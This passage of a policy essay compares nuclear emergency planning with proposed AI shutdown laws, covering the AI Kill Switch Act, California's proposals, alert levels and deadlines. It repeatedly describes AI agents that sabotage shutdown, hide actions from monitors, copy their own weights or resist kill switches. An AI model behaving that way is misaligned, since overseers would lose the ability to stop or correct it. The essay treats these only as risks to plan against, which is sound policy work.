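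Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to limit or shut down a system, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill was still in committee in late November.

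California may create a second recipient. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that would let "the state" order an immediate shutdown, but does not name an official. If both proposals became law, a developer in San Francisco could receive conflicting orders from the federal and state governments. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would give such an order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

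China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found no AI-related risk in the American National Preparedness Report.

### What officials could lawfully order

A governor responding to a General Emergency chooses among evacuation, sheltering and potassium iodide, and the law has long specified who may order each. An official responding to an AI alert would need a similarly short list of actions. The table lists six candidate actions and the American powers that seem closest to supporting them. Officials have rarely used these powers on AI, so the matches are tentative.

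| Action | Power that might support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the system and its safeguards | Voluntary testing agreements; requests for information under the Defense Production Act | Companies can leave the agreements, and Congress has to renew most of the act periodically |
| Warn infrastructure operators | None needed; CISA can also order emergency measures on civilian federal systems | CISA cannot give such orders to most private companies |
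| Order operators to protect themselves | Transport security directives for pipelines, railways and aviation; Energy Department emergency orders for the power grid | Each power covers one sector, and grid orders require the president to identify an emergency first |
| Cut off outside access to a model | Export controls | They restrict access by foreigners |
| Pause training or automated research inside a company | No clear power | The government would probably depend on the company's consent |
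| Remove runaway copies from other people's computers | Court warrants, which the FBI has used to delete malware remotely | A judge needs evidence of a crime, and an agent that nobody instructed may not have committed one |

The largest gap is in the fifth row. Export controls can keep a company's foreign employees away from a model, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did, but American staff could still use it to build its successor. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad. The act might therefore fit a case where a foreign government has a stolen model, but it is a poor fit for one where an American company loses control of its own system.

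The government also had a better source of information in 2024, because President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act's other main use is to make companies give priority to government contracts, so a court might doubt that it also allows officials to stop a company's research.

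State governors may have broader powers. According to the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. A governor might use such a law to close a data centre, but the operator would surely sue, and the same law would also give the governor many other powers.

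Legal power to halt an AI system is of little use without the technical means to do it. The Kill Switch Act would require covered developers to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable one of its capabilities or shut it down completely. Finer controls of this kind already exist for business software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. It also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would stop working without a valid operating licence.

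None of this helps much if an outsider has stolen the weights. Wasil and colleagues want most preparation for theft to be preventive because nobody can "unrelease" stolen weights. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also urges governments to strengthen the protection of model weights and algorithmic techniques. Such protection makes an emergency easier to contain, but officials would still need instructions for what to do if it failed.

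Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. In the second group, he argues, the only useful investment is in building resilience in advance, so that the AI has fewer systems to attack. Officials' list of actions therefore needs to include, besides shutdowns, protective measures that still work when the developer can no longer stop the system.

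### Matching each alert with an action

The closest AI equivalent of the reactor crew's decision diagram is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if its model gains a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. People who disagree about whether disaster is near can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little of the company until the capability appears. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) discussed which capabilities to use as triggers, or "tripwires".

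Most of these commitments were voluntary promises by companies about their own conduct. They do not specify what a government should do if the safeguards are missing, and a company can withdraw its promise. An online essay, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines that developers had agreed in 2020 to a list of apparently deceptive or misaligned AI behaviours that would trigger a pause. The essay argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything such a list would have contained, and that companies should pause. This argument relies on hindsight, and a real commitment would have defined deception more narrowly. But it shows how easily people can reinterpret a trigger after it has been met if they never wrote it down precisely.

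Federal agencies have begun to define AI incidents. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. If an outsider hijacks the agent, its actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition.

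That distinction helps find a fault in the agent, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to warn a hospital, which faces the same attack either way. The General Emergency class covers both an accidental meltdown and an armed takeover of the plant. An AI alert should likewise depend on the danger to others, whatever its cause.

The Kill Switch Act would let an official act on early signs of danger as well as completed harm. The early signs include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended AI conduct would also qualify. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The attack on Hugging Face,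 which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also wouldn't cover a model that a developer used to automate its own research but never sold.

Planners can match alerts with actions without predicting each emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that governments can define the response abilities they need across many uncertain futures more easily than they can compare the risks. A government might, for example, prepare to isolate a compromised network without knowing whether an AI agent or a human spy would compromise it. The task force behind the 10-mile zone reasoned similarly when it declined to base its plans on a single accident.

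The table would still need revision. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) proposes using evidence from monitored incidents to identify and refine "red lines", the thresholds of unacceptable risk. Nuclear licensees review their action levels with state and local authorities every year. An annual review would be a sensible minimum for AI, which is changing faster.

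### Deadlines, and what happens if nobody decides

The nuclear deadlines came from an estimate of how soon a release could begin. AI deadlines should likewise depend on how quickly harm could spread, but the proposed ones vary widely. The Kill Switch Act would give a developer 15 days to report an incident. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's experts would shorten the state's current 15-day deadline to 48 hours. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* also reports a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks.

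If OpenAI had noticed the Hugging Face attack on its first day, 11 July, and taken the full 15 days to report it, the report would have arrived on 26 July, almost two weeks after the attack ended. With a 48-hour deadline, the report would have arrived on the last day of the attack. Even a 24-hour deadline would be too slow for an official expected to help stop the attack.

An AI deadline could start when a monitor or test records the warning sign, even if no one has looked at it yet. A reactor crew likewise gains no time by failing to look at its instruments. This rule would give AI companies a reason to staff their monitoring around the clock.

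The nuclear rules are less useful for setting a default because they do not specify what happens if officials cannot confer in time. An AI plan could require the warnings to go out automatically and let restrictions on a company take effect for a short, fixed period unless an official lifted them. California's plan has only a partial default. An official would have to issue a shutdown order, which would then take effect immediately and stay in force during a court challenge, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consult two other senior officials before acting, but it should probably waive that requirement when they cannot be reached.

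### Exercises that stop a real model

Governments and companies already rehearse AI emergencies, mostly separately. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated AI emergencies in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each session. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Anthropic and OpenAI run private exercises on rogue AI, which cover, among other subjects, how to educate Congress after a major incident. It would be better to educate lawmakers before one happens.

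These exercises probably help the participants, but no outsider grades the results and nothing happens to a company that does badly. FEMA's evaluators, by contrast, can record a finding that eventually puts a reactor's licence at risk. An AI exercise should put the developer's night staff, the duty desk and the responsible official on the same call, with an evaluator timing them.

An AI shutdown is easier to test than an evacuation, because a developer can actually stop a model but a county can't empty a town for a test. The developer could move customers to an earlier version for an hour, cut off the newer one and measure how long each step took. California's experts want large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and Al Bayan reports that independent testers would periodically check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. Such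 tests are worth doing because kill switches can fail. Tom's Hardware mentions one that failed to stop a rogue agent, and the start-up responsible had to pause its testing.

The choice of tester also matters. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told California legislators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. FEMA's evaluators are already independent of licensees.

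### Who would pay

A duty desk is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Keeping two people on duty at all hours means filling 336 hours a week, which takes about ten staff after allowing for leave and training. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, the desk would cost a government $2.5 million a year. OpenAI's search of its records for past incidents was costing at least that much every five days. Inspectors, exercises and repairs to hospital networks would cost far more than the desk.

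Nuclear licensees pay for FEMA's work through fees that go into a dedicated fund. The closest equivalent in California's plan is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, but that money would support CalCompute, a public cloud computing service. An emergency desk that depended on annual appropriations could lose its staff in a year with few incidents.

### When the action ends

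Commerce lifted its June order against Anthropic after 18 days without explaining what had changed. Under California's clearer plan, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance. But officials would need a test for whether the imminent danger had passed, much as sheltering from a plume required a test for when it was safer to leave. For AI, the obvious test is whether someone outside the company has reproduced the fault and confirmed the repair.

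The Cato Institute proposes that a governor's emergency declaration lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days, and that each renewal require fresh evidence as well as a vote. This would stop restrictions from continuing only because nobody had lifted them. However, a legislature might be in recess or deadlocked when an order was due to lapse, which would allow a dangerous system to restart. The law could let a court extend the order briefly in that case.

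### Making the plan a condition of operating

Emergency planning around reactors is thorough largely because the NRC can refuse or suspend a licence without it. An American developer needs no licence to train or release a model, so the Kill Switch Act would rely on fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, those fines would equal about 1.5 percent and 15 percent of daily revenue. It might decide to pay rather than comply if a rival was close behind.

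California's experts would make safety standards mandatory and license auditors, but not developers. The state could go further by barring developers from using a model above a certain capability level until an auditor has certified the shutdown plan and the duty desk has tested that plan.

Such a rule would require the company to prepare, but governments can also fail to prepare. At Shoreham, the licensee suffered because the county refused to plan. A law on AI should therefore require the responsible agency to publish its plan by a set date and make a named official answerable to the legislature for it. Otherwise, a developer could meet every requirement and still have no one in government ready to receive its alert.

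Congress may not pass either kind of rule soon. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. As introduced, a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws.

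### An illustration: three alert levels for automated AI research

The automation of AI research is a good test case because the first signs would appear inside a company, perhaps long before anyone outside was harmed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that governments maintain emergency plans for several outcomes of very rapid AI progress, including a loss of control. California's experts propose requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated research, and letting the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The governor's announcement gives no level at which the cap would apply.

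In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times faster, and the next makes it ten times faster. The hypothetical scheme below borrows those two figures, and its numbers are only meant to show how the parts could fit together. It assumes that Congress has set up a duty desk at CISA and given the secretary of homeland security power over AI systems used inside companies.

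| Level | Trigger | Deadline for telling the desk | Prepared action | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | AI at least doubles the speed of research | 24 hours | Government testers inspect the safeguards and watch a shutdown drill within 7 days | Speed stays below the trigger for 3 months |
| 2. Restrict | Research runs at 5 times normal speed, or an agent evades a control | 1 hour | The developer adds no computing power to automated research; the desk warns infrastructure operators within 4 hours | Outside testers confirm that the controls work, and the secretary agrees |
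| 3. Stop | Research runs at 10 times normal speed and staff cannot show that they can stop it, or an agent copies its weights elsewhere | 15 minutes | The developer suspends automated research at once; cloud companies look for copies; operators put agreed defences in place | Outside testers confirm the cause and the repair, and the secretary agrees |

The secretary has 24 hours at level 2, and 2 hours at level 3, to confirm or change the action. If neither the secretary nor a deputy decides in time, the action stands for 72 hours from the developer's call and then lapses. A confirmed order lapses after 14 days unless the secretary renews it based on new evidence.

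"Speed" has to mean the speed of whole research projects. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A company whose AI did 80 percent of the work ten times faster would therefore finish projects about 3.6 times faster, which is level 1. The gain could not exceed five times while people still did the other 20 percent, however fast the AI became. A tenfold gain would require AI to do more than 90 percent of the work. Without a fixed definition, a company could describe the same system as "ten times faster" or "3.6 times faster", and might pick the figure that kept it at the lower level.

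Suppose that at 02:00 on a Saturday, a monitor shows an agent sending model weights to an outside server. By 02:15 the company has suspended its automated research and called the desk. The duty officer verifies the call and sends the prepared warnings by 02:30. The secretary is on a flight and the deputy does not answer, so at 04:15 the suspension continues by default until 02:15 on Tuesday. On Sunday, testers discover that an engineer had ordered the transfer as a backup. The secretary lifts the suspension at 18:15 that day, after the company has lost 40 hours of automated research.

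This false alarm does the company some harm, but the operators' response is the larger danger. If "agreed defences" meant disconnecting hospitals from the internet, operators could harm patients because of an engineer's backup. They should therefore begin with measures that cause little disruption, such as extra monitoring and urgent repairs, and disconnect systems only after someone has confirmed a runaway copy. As with an evacuation, the proposed action has to be likely to do more good than harm.

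Under present law, most of the scheme would depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. The government could inspect a system at level 1 if the company had agreed to testing, and it could send the warnings. It has no clear power to impose the restrictions at levels 2 and 3, and the Kill Switch Act would not give it that power over a model the company kept to itself.

### Where a reactor is a poor guide

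A nuclear evacuation moves people away from the hazard while the licensee works separately to control it. Most of the proposed AI actions would restrain the hazard itself, so they would fall on the company that gave the warning. A nuclear licensee already loses money when its reactor fails, and declaring a General Emergency adds fairly little to that loss. An AI developer, however, might lose income from a working, profitable model because it declared an alert.

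That gives a developer a reason to test less, to interpret a threshold generously or to wait for one more result. A law could make declaring late worse for the developer than declaring early, and could let resident auditors raise the alert themselves. It could also ensure that declaring the lowest level has almost no consequences for the developer, as with level 1 above. But people inside the company would usually see the evidence first, and they would know how a declaration might affect its share price.

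A plan for AI alerts also couldn't rely on geography. Around a reactor, planners can use distance and wind to decide which towns should leave and which should stay. An AI agent looking for a flaw in a widely used program could attack a clinic in Ohio and a water company in Spain in the same minute, however far they are from its data centre. Instead of a map, planners would need an up-to-date register of which essential services use which software and who can repair it at night. Many operators don't have a complete list of their own software, so the register may be the hardest part of the plan to prepare.

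Stopping one model may also leave most of the danger in place. A meltdown in one reactor does not cause a meltdown in another, but a rival developer may be only months behind with a similar model, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. Al Bayan reports that, according to California's plan, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. For those models, the warnings to operators would matter more than the shutdown order.

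Nuclear planners could also start from a published study of how accidents might unfold. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that escapes control, so AI thresholds will be cruder for some time, and planners should expect to change them more often.

### Objections to deciding in advance

False alarms are the easiest objection to quantify. Suppose the 40-hour stop in the illustration cost the developer $40 million. Suppose also that it would prevent all the damage from a real emergency, and that this damage would be $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law. Stopping would then be worthwhile if more than 4 percent of such alarms were real. Nobody yet knows the true share. The Cato Institute argues that a company's internal warning should not justify emergency powers without independent scrutiny. In the nuclear system, officials act on the licensee's word,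 but the action levels are agreed beforehand and officials can refuse the advice they receive. A sensible compromise for AI is to let the developer's word alone trigger warnings and very short pauses, and to require an independent finding for anything longer.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a compulsory kill switch is premature. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), he predicts that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. He also doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. Thierer is probably right that the developer will nearly always act first. California's plan assumes this, since the state would step in only if a company could not or would not contain the danger. I think his doubt about speed is a better argument for rehearsals than for giving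 officials no such power.

History partly supports waiting for a crisis before making rules. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) observes that durable rules seldom come from foresight alone, and cites the nuclear safety norms that followed Chernobyl and the bank rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. American planning around reactors also dates from an accident. But governments that wait for a crisis tend to settle the limits of their powers after using them, as several American states did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government could decide now who will receive an alert, who will deputise for that person and which telephone number to call, because those decisions will be useful whatever AI turns out to do. It has less reason to fix numerical thresholds in a statute.

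The fear of concentrated power is harder to answer, because an official who can shut down an AI company in an emergency can also threaten one that has displeased the president. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the Pentagon tried in 2026 to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law meant for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation. Alan Rozenshtein argues from the June export order that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

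That power exists with or without a plan, but a plan can restrict it by requiring written reasons, an independent finding, the mildest sufficient measure and an expiry date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also proposes that governments share key information about their own AI systems and give citizens the means to detect and contest unlawful uses. These limits work mainly after the first hours, because waiting for a court to review an order before it takes effect would lose the time the plan was meant to save. A president willing to invent an emergency could do real damage in 72 hours, especially to a small company.

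Governments will also want to keep some of the plan secret, because attackers can use a public warning about an unrepaired flaw to find it. The classified test and unpublished framework under the June 2026 executive order keep much more secret than this requires. Officials can publish who receives an alert, what each level means, which actions follow and when they end, while sending the details of a flaw only to the people who have to repair it. Those details will leak if thousands of operators receive them, so operators need to be able to make repairs within hours of the warning. Many hospitals and small water companies cannot do that today.
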